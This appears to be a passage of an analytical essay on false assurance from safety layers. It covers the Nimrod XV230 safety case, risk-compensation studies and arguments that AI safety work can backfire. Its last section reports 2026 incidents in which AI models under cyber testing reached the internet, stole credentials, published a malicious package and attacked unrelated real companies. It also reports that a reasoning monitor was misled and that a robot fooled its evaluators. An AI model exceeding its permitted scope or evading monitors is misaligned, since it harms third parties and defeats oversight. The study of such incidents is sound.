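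When BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004, 40% of the hazards were still "Open" and 30% were "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk from the duct, was in both groups, so between 40% and 70% of the hazards had at least one of these gaps. Many entries contained only a vague recommendation for further work. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had given the misleading impression at the handover meetings that the task was complete, and had deliberately not disclosed how much remained open.

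QinetiQ was supposed to check this work. According to the executive summary, it did not make sure that BAE Systems had rated the risks properly or supplied evidence for the controls. It sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical handover meeting and later signed off the work without reading any of the BAE Systems reports. QinetiQ had never clarified its role, and the project team had failed to properly appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case.

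The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully either. In the final phase, it had to assess the hazards that BAE Systems had left open, and it rated the duct fire "Tolerable". George Baber, who had led the team, later told the inquest that the hazard assessment contained mistakes. Army Technology reported that he called having fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot-air pipe a "fundamental design flaw".

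### Who relied on the safety case

The handover in 2004 is clear evidence of false assurance. The project team and QinetiQ signed off BAE Systems' analysis because they believed it was finished, when a large part of it was still open. They would have discovered this by counting the open entries in the hazard log. Haddon-Cave concluded both that the safety case had failed and that the people at the handover had been lulled into a false sense of security.

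It is harder to show that this belief kept anyone from repairing the duct. In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought the burst should have been a "wake up call". The safety case was still four months from completion, so the team had time to look at the hazard again. But the team may have been complacent because of the aircraft's long record, regardless of what the safety case contained.

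They were also under pressure to save money. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of Haddon-Cave's review, describes a target to cut the logistics organisation's costs by 20% in about five years. Baber and a colleague gave the safety case less attention than it needed because they were preoccupied with savings and reorganisation. In 1998 an internal review warned that shrinking resources and growing demands threatened the Nimrod's safety. Notes of a meeting that September dismissed its concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

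An honest safety case might therefore have met the same response. But according to a BBC report copied in the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, Baber told the inquest that the Nimrod would not have been passed as safe to fly if the team had known in 2004 what it knew later. He was speaking with hindsight about his own decisions, but his answer gives some support to the view that better information would have mattered.

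According to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, the maintainers and operators at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's home base, had no part in drawing up the safety case, and very few knew it existed. The document itself gave the crews no false assurance, but they depended on decisions made by people who trusted it.

Haddon-Cave also told the engineers that safety cases in general had become "positively dangerous". There is less evidence that the Nimrod's safety case was worse than none. The RAF had flown the aircraft with the same flaws for years before anyone began writing it. If completing it changed neither the number of flights nor the care people took, the danger stayed the same (k = 1 and m = 1).

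The safety case would have done net harm if officials had dropped other checks because of it. The ministry lost full airworthiness audits and its Inspectorate of Flight Safety during these years, but Haddon-Cave attributed this to cuts and reorganisation. The ministry clearly lost its best opportunity to find the fault because the safety case was bad.

### The dispute over confirmation bias

Leveson (2016) points out in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* that regulators differ in how they decide that a system is safe enough and in the evidence they demand. Some prescribe particular precautions and check that the developer has taken them. Others require a safety case, in which the developer argues that the system is safe. Leveson objects that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes and to interpret evidence in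 its favour. She argues that regulators can succumb too, by adopting the developer's way of thinking when they should be acting as adversaries.

The people who signed off the Nimrod safety case had not looked at the unfinished work on its open hazards, so their main error was not a biased reading of the evidence. *CoDefeater* (2024) cites the crash as an example of confirmation bias, which does fit the belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway". In the official review, Haddon-Cave blamed this safety case and the ministry's way of producing such documents, but he called the method itself invaluable and recommended keeping it. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* overstates his position when it reports that the review blamed the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident.

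Leveson's critics also ask why confirmation bias should be worse with safety cases than without them. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, an exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2014) pointed to civil aviation, where American regulators let designated engineers, often employed by the manufacturer, approve technical data on their behalf. He asked why these engineers did not suffer from confirmation bias too if it was such a large problem.

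In a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, an engineer reported that some companies submit the same case for the same equipment under both systems, and that assessors approach it in much the same way. These are the impressions of experienced people, and nobody in the exchange counted errors under the two systems. Still, they suggest that replacing safety cases with a checklist would not be enough to avoid the problem.

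Defenders of safety cases accept that the bias is a risk and propose a better method. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) requires safety case authors to search for "defeaters", or specific doubts about the argument, and record what became of each. A defeater may challenge the claim itself, as the burst duct on XV227 does, or the support for the claim, for example by pointing out that most of the Nimrod's 30-year record predates heavy use of refuelling. For the most important claims, a separate author can write a counter-case arguing that the system is unsafe. Outside reviewers also help, but they usually arrive late in the work.

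The method also asks how well each piece of evidence distinguishes a safe system from an unsafe one. A simple measure is

probability of the evidence if the claim is true / probability of the evidence if it is false.

Suppose the claim is that a duct fire will occur once in 1,000 years of the fleet's operation, and the alternative is once in 50 years. The chance of 30 years without a fire is about 97% if the claim is true and 55% if the alternative is true. The fire-free record is only 1.8 times as likely under the claim, so it is weak evidence. Now suppose an inspection would find sound insulation and no route for fuel to reach the duct 95% of the time if the claim were true, but only 5% of the time if it were false. That finding would be 19 times as likely if the claim were true. A team that made this comparison in 2004 would have had a reason to inspect the bay instead of citing the aircraft's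 age.

The Nimrod safety case already had crude versions of the defenders' remedies, though. The open entries in the hazard log were recorded doubts, and QinetiQ was the outside challenger. Neither helped, because nobody had to resolve the doubts before signing and QinetiQ did not read the reports. Recording doubts is useful only if a serious one blocks approval until someone refutes it, fixes the problem or openly accepts the remaining risk. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the same rule to AI systems.

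Authors can also fill a safety case with weak doubts that are easy to dismiss. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that such "confidence-inflating" defeaters, like made-up measures of confidence, can create an illusion of rigour. It recommends recording how serious each doubt is and why the author dismissed it, so that a reviewer can check the reasoning. Such a record would have made it easier for anyone who read it to challenge the "Tolerable" rating for the duct fire.

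### How thin the evidence is

Nobody has established whether safety cases reduce accidents. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases, note that most safety activities lack good evidence of whether they are effective or worth their cost. They reject some objections to safety cases as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write the cases only at the end of development, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible.

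*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) observed that little was known even about what safety experts thought of the benefits and difficulties of safety cases. Surveys could fill that gap, but they would not measure how many accidents safety cases prevent.

The Nimrod accident does not settle the debate over safety cases for either side. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) cites Haddon-Cave's conclusion that a proper safety case would have saved XV230 as evidence that safety cases are crucial when used effectively. His conclusion is plausible, because the duct was visible and the hazard was already in the log. But it is a judgement about what would have happened in one accident, and it does not compare safety cases with other ways of finding the same fault, such as a thorough inspection by maintainers.

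A proper comparison of fleets with and without safety cases would be difficult because serious accidents are rare. Suppose one aircraft fleet in 50 suffers a fatal technical failure in a decade, and safety cases halve that risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need more than 2,000 fleets of each kind. It would be more practical to plant known faults in descriptions of several systems, give the descriptions to reviewers using different methods and count how many faults each group finds.

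### Haddon-Cave's remedies

Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to rename safety cases "risk cases", because their purpose was to manage risk, not to assume safety. Each type of aircraft would have one concise risk case covering its whole life, with a single register of risks. The regulator and the armed services would write it themselves, with a major role for the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. He summed up the qualities he wanted with the acronym SHAPED: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite.

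Haddon-Cave made these proposals in response to faults he had found in military safety cases generally. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft produced long documents that gave minor hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. The documents often described an old aircraft as designed, ignoring decades of wear. He also warned against diagrams of claims and evidence that were several yards long. He recommended an article by Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at York University, who had observed that such diagrams can make authors and readers overconfident.

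A shorter document by people who know the aircraft should make a gap like H73 easier to spot. But bringing the work in-house does not make the people doing it independent. The Nimrod project team, which rated the duct fire "Tolerable", was part of the ministry. If the regulator owns the risk case, it also needs somebody else to challenge its judgement.

Haddon-Cave criticised auditors for checking process rather than substance. Pennington, who chaired an inquiry into a 2005 outbreak of E. coli in South Wales, found the same weakness in food inspection. The outbreak caused 157 cases, mostly in schoolchildren, and one death. The butcher responsible had a written food safety plan that claimed meat cooled at a physically impossible speed. Inspectors did not notice, though they could have tested the claim with a thermometer and a clock.

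In December 2009 the Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, told the House of Commons that the government would create a military aviation authority and change how it managed airworthiness and dealt with industry, according to the UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009). The new name for safety cases did not last. The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC*, a manual for military aircraft, still uses the old one, but it has a chapter on common pitfalls with the Nimrod as an example. The Office for Nuclear Regulation includes the review's list of shortcomings in its guidance for inspectors of nuclear sites.

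## Whether people take more risk when they believe they are protected

A safety layer that stops nothing, such as the Nimrod's safety case, may be worse than no layer, depending mostly on k, the factor by which belief in the layer multiplies exposure to danger. Because m is 1 for such a layer, any k above 1 meets the condition for net harm (k × m > 1). Harm rises by 5% if k is 1.05 and triples if k is 3.

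Economists and psychologists use the term "risk compensation" for the tendency to take more risk when protected. Many of their studies concern safety layers that work, such as seat belts. The results are also relevant to layers that don't work, because someone who can't tell the difference should behave the same way with either.

### Seat belts

In the mid to late 1960s the US government made safety features compulsory in cars, including, according to Econlib, seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windshields, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that annual highway deaths would be 20% higher without these features. In 1975 the Chicago economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers who feel safer drive less carefully, and estimated that this had cancelled the benefit.

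Drivers would not have had to become very reckless for that to happen. If deaths would be 20% higher without the devices, the devices reduce deaths to 1/1.2, or about 83%, of what they would otherwise be. A 20% rise in dangerous driving (k = 1.2) brings the product back to 1.

Other researchers soon disagreed. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) cited studies in which seat belts and federal standards had substantially reduced deaths among people in cars. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but the protective effect of the devices appeared to far outweigh it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt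 Up*, by Peltzman and Strong, Peltzman called his own study "a primitive piece of work". He added that his critics accept the basic theory and that the continuing debate is about how large the response is in specific cases.

Pedestrian deaths offer a way to measure the size of this effect. A seat belt can't protect a pedestrian, so if belts make drivers careless, more pedestrians should die as more drivers wear them. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, looked for this pattern in all 50 American states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. Because the states passed their seat-belt laws in different years, Cohen and Einav could separate the effect of the laws from nationwide trends.

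Cohen and Einav also had surveys of how many people wore belts. They used only the changes in belt use that the laws had produced, because people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, so deaths and belt use could rise together even if belts changed nobody's driving. A law that let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt raised use by about 22 percentage points, while one that let police fine unbelted drivers only after stopping them for something else raised it by about 11.

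As belt use rose, deaths among people in cars fell, while deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists did not change significantly. Cohen and Einav could reproduce some earlier findings of risk compensation without the correction, but these disappeared once they applied it.

Their estimates do leave room for a modest effect. They calculated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would prevent 4% to 8% of all traffic deaths, while the federal government expected about 14%. Suppose riskier driving explained the whole difference. Deaths would then be 92% to 96% of their earlier level instead of 86%, so k would be between

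0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07 and 0.96 / 0.86 = 1.12.

This is an average over everyone on the road, and the drivers who had just started wearing belts would have changed more. But the federal estimate may have been too high, in which case k would be closer to 1.

*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the analysis with another 22 years of data. The stricter laws cut deaths among car occupants by 5% to 9%. The main models again detected no increase in deaths among people outside the cars, but a few alternative models did. For example, when populous states were given more weight, three of four versions linked an upgrade from a weak law to a strict one with more deaths outside cars. A small effect would be hard to detect, since only about 5,000 people outside cars died each year in Cohen and Einav's period, compared with 35,000 car occupants.

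### Cycle helmets

*Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 23 studies of whether cyclists who wear helmets take more risks, as opponents of compulsory helmets often argue. Eighteen studies did not support this claim, three had mixed results and two supported it. Ten of the 23 suggested that cyclists with helmets behave more safely than those without.

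Those ten studies are weaker evidence than they look, because people who choose to wear a helmet may be more careful anyway. A helmet could make them slightly less careful and still leave them safer than other cyclists. Only three of the 23 studies compared the same people with and without a helmet, and Esmaeilikia and colleagues counted all three against risk compensation.

One of the three had a result that is harder to classify. Norwegian cyclists who normally wore a helmet rode more slowly without it, while people unused to helmets rode at the same speed either way. Esmaeilikia and colleagues argue that slowing down without a helmet does not show that putting one on makes anyone speed up, which is correct for new users. But k compares behaviour with and without the belief in protection, so it is above 1 for habitual wearers who slow down without a helmet. The unfamiliar feeling of a bare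 head could also have slowed them.

The two supportive studies came from the same British laboratory. In the first, Ian Walker measured how closely cars passed him as he cycled. They came closer on average when he wore a helmet, which would mean that drivers' belief that he was protected put him in more danger. *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing*, a re-analysis by Olivier and Walter, found no link between wearing a helmet and cars passing within one metre. Walker was also the only cyclist in the original study.

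The laboratory's second study comes closer to testing a safety layer that does not work, because the helmet could not protect anyone from the risk involved. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, told 80 people that they were taking part in an eye-tracking experiment. They randomly assigned each person to wear the eye tracker on either a cycle helmet or a baseball cap. Participants then inflated a balloon on a computer screen, earning pretend money with each pump. They could bank the money at any time, but lost it if the balloon burst first, at a random point between 1 and 128 pumps.

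In a balloon-pumping game, people wearing helmets pumped an average of 40.4 times on balloons that did not burst, and people wearing caps pumped 31.1 times. The chance of bursting the balloon rises roughly in proportion to the number of pumps a player aims for, so people in helmets took about 1.3 times the risk (k ≈ 1.3). But the participants thought the helmet was a mount for the eye tracker, and reported anxiety did not differ between the two groups. Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet unconsciously brought ideas of safety to mind. If so, the experiment shows an effect of wearing a helmet but not false assurance, which requires a belief that the helmet protects. One experiment with pretend money is also a weak basis for predicting behavior in traffic.

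Seat belts and cycle helmets provide enough protection to offset a large increase in risk-taking. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, a review of earlier meta-analyses, concluded that the reduction in deaths and serious injuries probably outweighs any change in behaviour, and that it was unclear whether such changes helped or hurt. A safety layer that does not work provides no protection to offset riskier behaviour, so its effect on safety depends on whether people become more or less careful.

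### A pill that might be a placebo

A placebo-controlled drug trial comes close to an ideal test of a safety layer that doesn't work, because some participants believe a useless pill is protecting them. In the iPrEx trial, researchers randomly assigned 2,499 men who have sex with men and transgender women in six countries to take a daily pill containing either a drug to prevent HIV infection or a placebo. They also asked participants which one they thought they were taking.

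That question was essential because, as *Statistical issues in trials of preexposure prophylaxis* explains, comparing the drug and placebo groups can't measure risk compensation. Neither group knows which pill it has, so both should feel equally protected. *No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation in the iPrEx Trial* (Marcus, Glidden and colleagues, 2013) instead compared participants by which pill they believed they had. After 12 weeks, 553 thought they had the drug, 223 thought they had the placebo and 1,429 did not know.

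Among people who reported no receptive anal sex without a condom before the trial, those who believed they had the drug were 0.9 times as likely to report it later as those who believed they had the placebo. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, was 0.6 to 1.4. Because people may not report such behaviour honestly, Marcus and colleagues also compared rates of new syphilis infections, which did not differ by belief.

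The HIV results among people who received the placebo are the most useful here because the placebo prevented no infections (m = 1), so the ratio of infection rates between believers and non-believers estimates k directly. The ratio was 0.8, with an interval from 0.4 to 1.8. Belief in an ineffective pill may therefore have made no difference or reduced risk slightly, but the data are also compatible with an 80% increase.

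However, the trial did not randomly assign participants' beliefs about which pill they had. Those who thought they had the drug had already reported more partners before the trial, an average of 12.8 in three months compared with 7.7. A researcher who measured behaviour only during the trial might have mistaken this difference for an effect of the pill. Participants also received monthly counselling and knew that their pill might be a placebo. Only about a quarter thought the drug was highly effective. Someone who fully trusts a supposedly proven device might respond differently.

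In *Effect of pre-exposure prophylaxis on risky sexual behaviour of female sex workers*, Toh, Lépine and colleagues (2025) studied the same kind of drug in Dakar, Senegal, among users who knew it was real. They randomly chose which of 500 women to refer for the drug first. Three to eight months later, referred women were 11 percentage points more likely to report using a condom with each of their last three clients. The trial measured reliance on a working layer, the women reported their own condom use, and only 308 of them were in the final analysis. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a large k in that group.

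### Guards, second checkers and automatic aids

People may pay less attention when they believe that another person or a machine is also watching. Scott Sagan's 2004 argument about guards at nuclear sites relies partly on this kind of shirking. He also described shared failures, which do not depend on what anyone believes. These raise m, the share of dangerous events that get through, even if every guard stays alert.

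Shirking by working guards has to be severe before a second guard makes a site less secure. Suppose one guard misses 10% of intruders. Two equally alert guards who fail independently would both miss only 1%. If each relies on the other and starts missing 20%, the pair misses 4%, which is still better than one guard. The pair becomes worse only when each guard misses more than

√0.10 = about 32%,

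or more than three times as many as before. This supports Matthew Bunn's view that extra guards can still bring a substantial benefit. Ghaffarzadegan's simulation doesn't settle the matter, because a simulation can't establish how much real guards relax.

The same arithmetic applies when a second nurse checks a dose of medicine. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose without seeing the first nurse's answer. If the second nurse sees the answer first, the check is primed, and an error in the calculation may look right to both. Suppose the first nurse makes 20 errors in 1,000 doses, an independent check catches 90% of them, and a primed one catches 40%. Then 2 errors get past the independent check and 12 get past the primed one.

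Priming also means that a smaller rise in the first nurse's errors would cancel the benefit of the check. The first nurse would have to make ten times as many errors to cancel the benefit of an independent check (1/0.1), but only 1.7 times as many with a primed one (1/0.6). If the second nurse signs without looking, as QinetiQ did with the Nimrod safety case, any extra carelessness by the first leaves patients worse off than if there were no check.

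To find out whether nurses become less careful when a second nurse will check their work, researchers would have to record the first nurse's errors before the second nurse corrects them. Comparing only the errors that reach patients gives the product k × m, which could show whether checking helps but not whether the first nurse became less careful. The comparison could also understate the benefit of double checking if hospitals require it mainly for the medicines that are easiest to get wrong.

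People who use an automatic aid can likewise miss a fault because the aid did not flag it, which psychologists call a form of automation bias. The Buncefield supervisors apparently waited for level alarms that were not working, whereas the operator who left a filling operation to its automatic cut-off relied on a layer that could still work.

An accident report can't provide k in either case, because nobody knows how often the same people would have missed the danger without the aid. Researchers could measure it in an experiment by asking volunteers to watch a set of instruments, giving half of them an aid, and setting the aid to give no warning during some faults. During those faults the aid is a dead layer, so k is the rate at which its users miss them divided by the rate for people working without it. To judge whether the aid did more harm than good overall, the researchers would also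 have to include faults that it does flag.

### Two arguments that AI safety work can backfire

Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, apply the idea of false assurance to AI alignment, which they define as the extent to which an AI system acts as its developer intended. They worry that some alignment work could create "a false sense of security" among developers, regulators or the public. The argument has four steps:

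1. The work makes an AI system, or AI in general, appear safer than it is.
2. People who decide about deployment or regulation believe the appearance.
3. They therefore deploy a dangerous system or leave out another precaution.
4. The resulting harm is greater than the harm the work prevents.

Good evidence supports the first step. Guest and colleagues describe a robot that was supposed to learn to grasp objects but instead placed its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only looked to the human evaluators as if it had grasped the object. They also mention jailbreaks, in which users get around an AI system's safeguards. Another possibility is "safety-washing", in which a developer does work mainly to look safe.

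The later steps are harder to establish. Guest and colleagues suggest that it may have been good for the world that Microsoft did not train its Bing chatbot better before releasing it. Existing techniques could have made the chatbot less blatantly misaligned, but might not have worked on more capable systems. Its visible misbehaviour made more people aware of misalignment without causing much harm. This is a reasonable conjecture about one case, but to confirm it, someone would have to show that the publicity led to precautions people would otherwise have neglected, and that these outweighed the benefit of a better-behaved chatbot.

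Guest and colleagues consider alignment work extremely valuable and don't conclude that it should stop. They recommend that outside auditors assess risky systems, that researchers state whether a technique is likely to work on more capable systems, and that developers keep the ability to change or withdraw a system after release. The best objection to the pessimistic version of their argument is that these measures can correct the false belief without removing the protection.

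The paper also describes a problem it calls the dangerous valley, which can occur even when everyone's beliefs are accurate. Suppose releasing a system would bring 10 units of benefit, all of it to the developer, and 100 units of expected harm, a fifth of it to the developer. The developer would bear 20 units of harm, so it does not release the system. Alignment work then reduces the expected harm to 40 and the developer's share to 8. The developer now gains 2 units by releasing the system, but society as a whole loses 30. Better information would not change the developer's decision, so the remedy is a rule that makes it take account of the rest of the harm.

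Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, make a more radical argument. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher, but she would still fall, and the fall would be worse. It would be kinder to refuse. They apply the same reasoning to AI with four premises:

- **Certain failure.** A safety failure will occur. They suggest defining a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
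- **Getting worse.** The more powerful people expect AI to be at its first failure, the worse they should expect the world to be.
- **Comparison.** With safety measures, the expected power of AI at its first failure is higher.
- **Common decency.** People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

If all four are true, people should not provide safety measures of this kind. Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle in which apparently sound reasoning leads to an implausible conclusion. They exclude measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, which does not make the instruments more dangerous over time.

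Nobody in this argument has to hold a false belief. The chalk really does improve the climber's grip, and everyone may know that she will fall. What matters is that the protection allows the danger to grow. Let q be the chance of a failure with the safety measure divided by the chance without it, and let h be the factor by which the measure makes a failure worse. The measure does net harm when

q × h > 1.

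If failure is certain with or without the measure, q is 1 and the measure is harmful whenever h is above 1. If the measure cuts the chance of failure from 100% to 20% but makes a failure four times as bad, the product is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which is below 1, so the measure is worth having. The argument therefore depends mostly on its first premise.

Cappelen and colleagues argue that safety would have to become almost perfect as the possible damage from AI grew. Safety measures depend on fallible people, and perfection requires fine control, whereas a powerful system can do damage by acting almost at random. Even if safety usually keeps up, a brief lapse could be catastrophic. These are good reasons to expect a failure eventually if AI keeps becoming more powerful, but weaker reasons to expect one before people could decide to stop making it more powerful. Safety measures may prevent a failure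 long enough for people to make that decision. Cappelen and colleagues mention that people might choose not to build extremely powerful AI, but leave that possibility for further work.

Another objection is that later failures also count. In their own example, a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. Saving the village makes the first successful attack 15 times as large, but it also saves 2,000 lives. They accept that the village is worth saving if the later attacks will happen regardless, but reply that a small early disaster might prevent a larger one by prompting better precautions. That may be true, but it is an extra claim about how people respond to disasters, and the four premises do not establish it.

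A third response is to limit the damage of a failure instead of trying to prevent it. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such measures can change when failures happen. If damage grows with the square of time, a failure in year 5 does 25 units of damage. An even chance of failure in year 2 or year 8 has the same average date, but the average damage is (4 + 64) / 2 = 34 units. They concede that some measures both prevent failures and limit the damage. Handles on the rock face would help the climber go higher and give her something to grab as she fell, so they could be a great idea.

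### When k is likely to be large

The driving and helmet studies give little reason to expect k to be much above 1 for ordinary users of protective equipment, but the HIV trial could not rule out a larger effect. If k for a dead layer is around 1.1, the layer is worse than none, but most of the loss comes from not having the working layer people think they have. For example, if 100 people would die without seat belts, a belt that halved deaths would prevent 50 of those deaths, while a dead belt with a k of 1.1 would prevent none and add ten.

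*PrEP Use Among Female Sex Workers*, another study of HIV-prevention pills, sets out four conditions for risk compensation. People must be able to see the protection, feel protected by it, have a motive to take more risk and be free to do so. The study used biological markers instead of participants' own reports and found no increase in unprotected sex. Many participants had missed pills, which may have kept them from feeling protected. Toh and colleagues note that risk compensation seems more evident in newer research on these drugs among men who have sex with men, perhaps because people have become more confident that the drugs work.

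Racing drivers meet all four conditions, because taking more risk may help them win. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimated that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. From 1963 to 1973, safety changes did not, on average, change the number of driver casualties. If a change halved the risk, drivers must have doubled their exposure for casualties to stay the same (k = 2).

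People may also have a strong motive to take more risk when a safety measure lets them resume something they have been avoiding. Yan, Bayham and colleagues (2021), in *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic*, used location data from mobile devices and found that Americans under mask orders spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home and visited restaurants more often. For someone normally out for four hours a day, 24 extra minutes would be a 10% increase. Masks would then have to prevent more than about 9% of infections to reduce the total, and more than that if people spent the extra time in unusually risky places. Yan and colleagues could not tell whether transmission rose or fell.

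The largest values of k come from decisions to remove another layer or to begin a dangerous activity. In the filling operation, k was 100 once the operator walked away. A manager's decision can raise k for many workers at once. If a company would run a dangerous process ten times a year without an alarm and 200 times a year with it, k is 20 even if every worker is just as careful. The alarm would reduce the total number of accidents only if it prevented more than 95% of those that would otherwise happen in the 200 runs.

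## AI cyber tests that were wrongly believed to be offline, 2026

In 2026 several AI developers had their models' hacking ability tested with the usual safeguards off, on machines they believed had no internet access. Some of the machines were online, and the models broke into the systems of real organisations. The developers wrote down much of what they had believed, and they changed their behaviour as soon as they learned that some machines were online. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, starting with its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

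### Why testers switch safeguards off

Criminals could use a model that is good at finding weaknesses in software, so developers measure this ability before release. A common test is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the tester hides a secret, the flag, on a machine in a made-up company's network, and the model has to break in and retrieve it.

AI products usually include classifiers, programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs and block content such as requests to write malware. If the classifiers stay on during a test, a low score may only show that they work. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 challenges and the classifiers block 55 of those. The model scores 5, and its developer might decide it needs little protection, but anyone who got around the classifiers would have a model that solves 60. Testers therefore turn the classifiers off, but Anthropic's models kept their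 safety training, which is part of the model itself.

Without classifiers, the main protection for outsiders is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment where the model works. Testers make the fictional networks realistic so that the results apply to real attacks. As a result, a real company's website doesn't look out of place to a model that comes across it.

Developers often hire outside companies to build and run these tests. One of them, Irregular, opened in 2023 and has about 35 employees, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes running thousands of simulations before a model's release, usually within 48 to 72 hours.

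### Three break-ins that nobody had noticed

In the prompt for each test, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. But some of Irregular's test machines did have access. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and said that neither had known about the open connection.

It came to light because of an incident elsewhere. On 21 July OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had escaped from a sandbox. Two days later Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had entered the systems of three real organisations:

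- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library of code. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. The model used credentials from one of them, at a security company, to enter more of that company's systems.
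- An unreleased research model could not reach its fictional target, so it searched the internet for others and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real and had nothing to do with the test.

Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion.

The missing isolation was a hidden failure because most runs stayed inside the simulated network and looked the same as they would have in a sealed sandbox. Irregular put the incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, and they usually began after the model had taken hundreds of steps.

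### Who relied on the isolation

This is the clearest case of false assurance among those examined so far. Staff believed the machines were offline and ran models on them without the classifiers and monitoring that protect the public from released products. Anthropic wrote that this "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

Anthropic's and Irregular's reactions are even better evidence. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, when transcripts suggested that Claude might have reached the internet. It did not identify the three break-ins until the next day, so the possibility of an open connection was enough to stop the work. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular later cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests. At Buncefield, by contrast, staff kept using Tank 912 after learning that its high-level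 switch was not working.

One objection is that testers would have left the classifiers off anyway, because they wanted to measure the model's full ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) left them off in its July 2026 tests, and deliberately gave the models internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. OpenAI (2026) reported that AISI found 19 events in which models from two developers went beyond the limits of the test, even though the testers knew the models were connected to the internet.

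The belief that the tests were isolated better explains why other precautions were missing. AISI had specified which networks the models could attack, but not how they could use the internet. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour of detection. In Irregular's tests, the first known break-in happened in January and nobody noticed until the summer. Neither organisation has published figures that can be used to compare how often models caused harm in the two set-ups.

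The missing safeguards would probably have helped. Anthropic later tested several of them against the three incidents. The classifiers from one of its released models would have blocked all three, and a different set, designed to stop dangerous actions by AI agents, would have blocked two. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic was testing its own products on cases it already knew about, so these results are weak evidence of how well the safeguards would handle new cases.

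There was no isolation to limit the harm, so the harm depends on how much the belief in it raised exposure (k). If Anthropic and Irregular would not have run tests of this kind on machines they knew to be online, there would have been no exposure without the belief, and the belief caused all the harm. Their decisions in July make that plausible. AISI's decision shows that some testers would have gone ahead, in which case k would have been smaller.

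### The checks that were missing

Anthropic named several measures that either company could have taken to prevent the incidents or make them less likely: checking every route to the internet before the tests, monitoring the logs while the tests ran, and reading more of the transcripts or network records afterwards. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It had begun a company-wide security effort in April, but the effort had missed tests run by outside companies. After tests, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts.

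The prompt could have been a second safety layer. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access but had not told it to stay off the internet or specified which systems it could attack. When the isolation failed, the statement about access became false, so the prompt failed as a safeguard too. An instruction not to use the internet would still have applied. Anthropic now asks testers to write such limits as instructions instead of descriptions of the environment.

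Reading transcripts would have been a slow way to find the problem. Of the 141,006 runs, six contained a break-in. If a reviewer reads n runs chosen at random, the chance of missing all six is about

(1 − n / 141,006)^6.

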